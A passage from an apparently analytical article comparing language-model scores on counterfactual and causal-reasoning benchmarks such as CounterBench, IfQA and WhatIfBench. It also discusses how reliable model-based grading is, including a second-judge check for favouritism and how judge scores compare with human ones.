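The CounterBench scores are far above the near-chance results that Clarke and colleagues got from GPT-5.6 Sol with one-word answers. This supports the suspicion that the prompt contributed more to those low scores than the difficulty of the logic did.

The order of the models differs from test to test. Qwen3-Max came first on IfQA and fifth on WhatIfBench. The WhatIfBench ranking correlates at 0.94 with a general index of model ability, compared with 0.37 for CounterBench and 0.09 for IfQA. These figures are rough because there are only six models, but WhatIfBench scores may largely reflect general knowledge and thorough writing.

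Prompting raised GPT-5.5's final score modestly, to 67.3 with CausalCoT and 66.0 with CoIn, the two methods from the work on stated causal rules. CoIn also closed GPT-5.5's gap on the process metric between science (72.8) and history and society (57.4), bringing the scores to 69.2 and 69.6. The original gap may therefore have reflected how the model presented its historical explanations rather than a weaker grasp of historical causes.

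These results and CoBe's come from models that have since had successors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may understate what current models can do.

#### A second judge

WhatIfBench's grading has stronger support than CoBe's in one respect, because Wang and colleagues repeated it with a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5. They did this in case GPT-5.4 favoured GPT-5.5. The ranking was identical, and final scores changed by 0.6 points on average. GPT-5.5 rose slightly to 65.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell slightly to 58.9, so favouritism doesn't explain the result.

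The automatic scores also agreed well with human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 for the final score, compared with 0.94 between people. In a separate check of the graphs, people considered 93–95% of the extracted causal relations valid, but the judge accepted no more than 66% of the causal arrows from any model. The people and the judge presumably applied different standards, and the low process scores partly reflect how strict the judge's instructions are.

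Longer answers gained almost nothing, and answers that only restated the question got 6 out of 100, so padding does little to raise the judge's scores. The judge's consistency doesn't show that its criteria are right, because a second model that follows the same instructions will give high scores to the same things.

The first criterion for the question about female pilots, for example, requires a credible historical change that would have made them possible. An answer gets top marks if it traces this change back to earlier attitudes to women and aviation. The answer above scored only 3 out of 10 on this criterion because it went straight to the consequences. In CoBe, an answer that changed those earlier attitudes would be wrong, because the past has to stay fixed.
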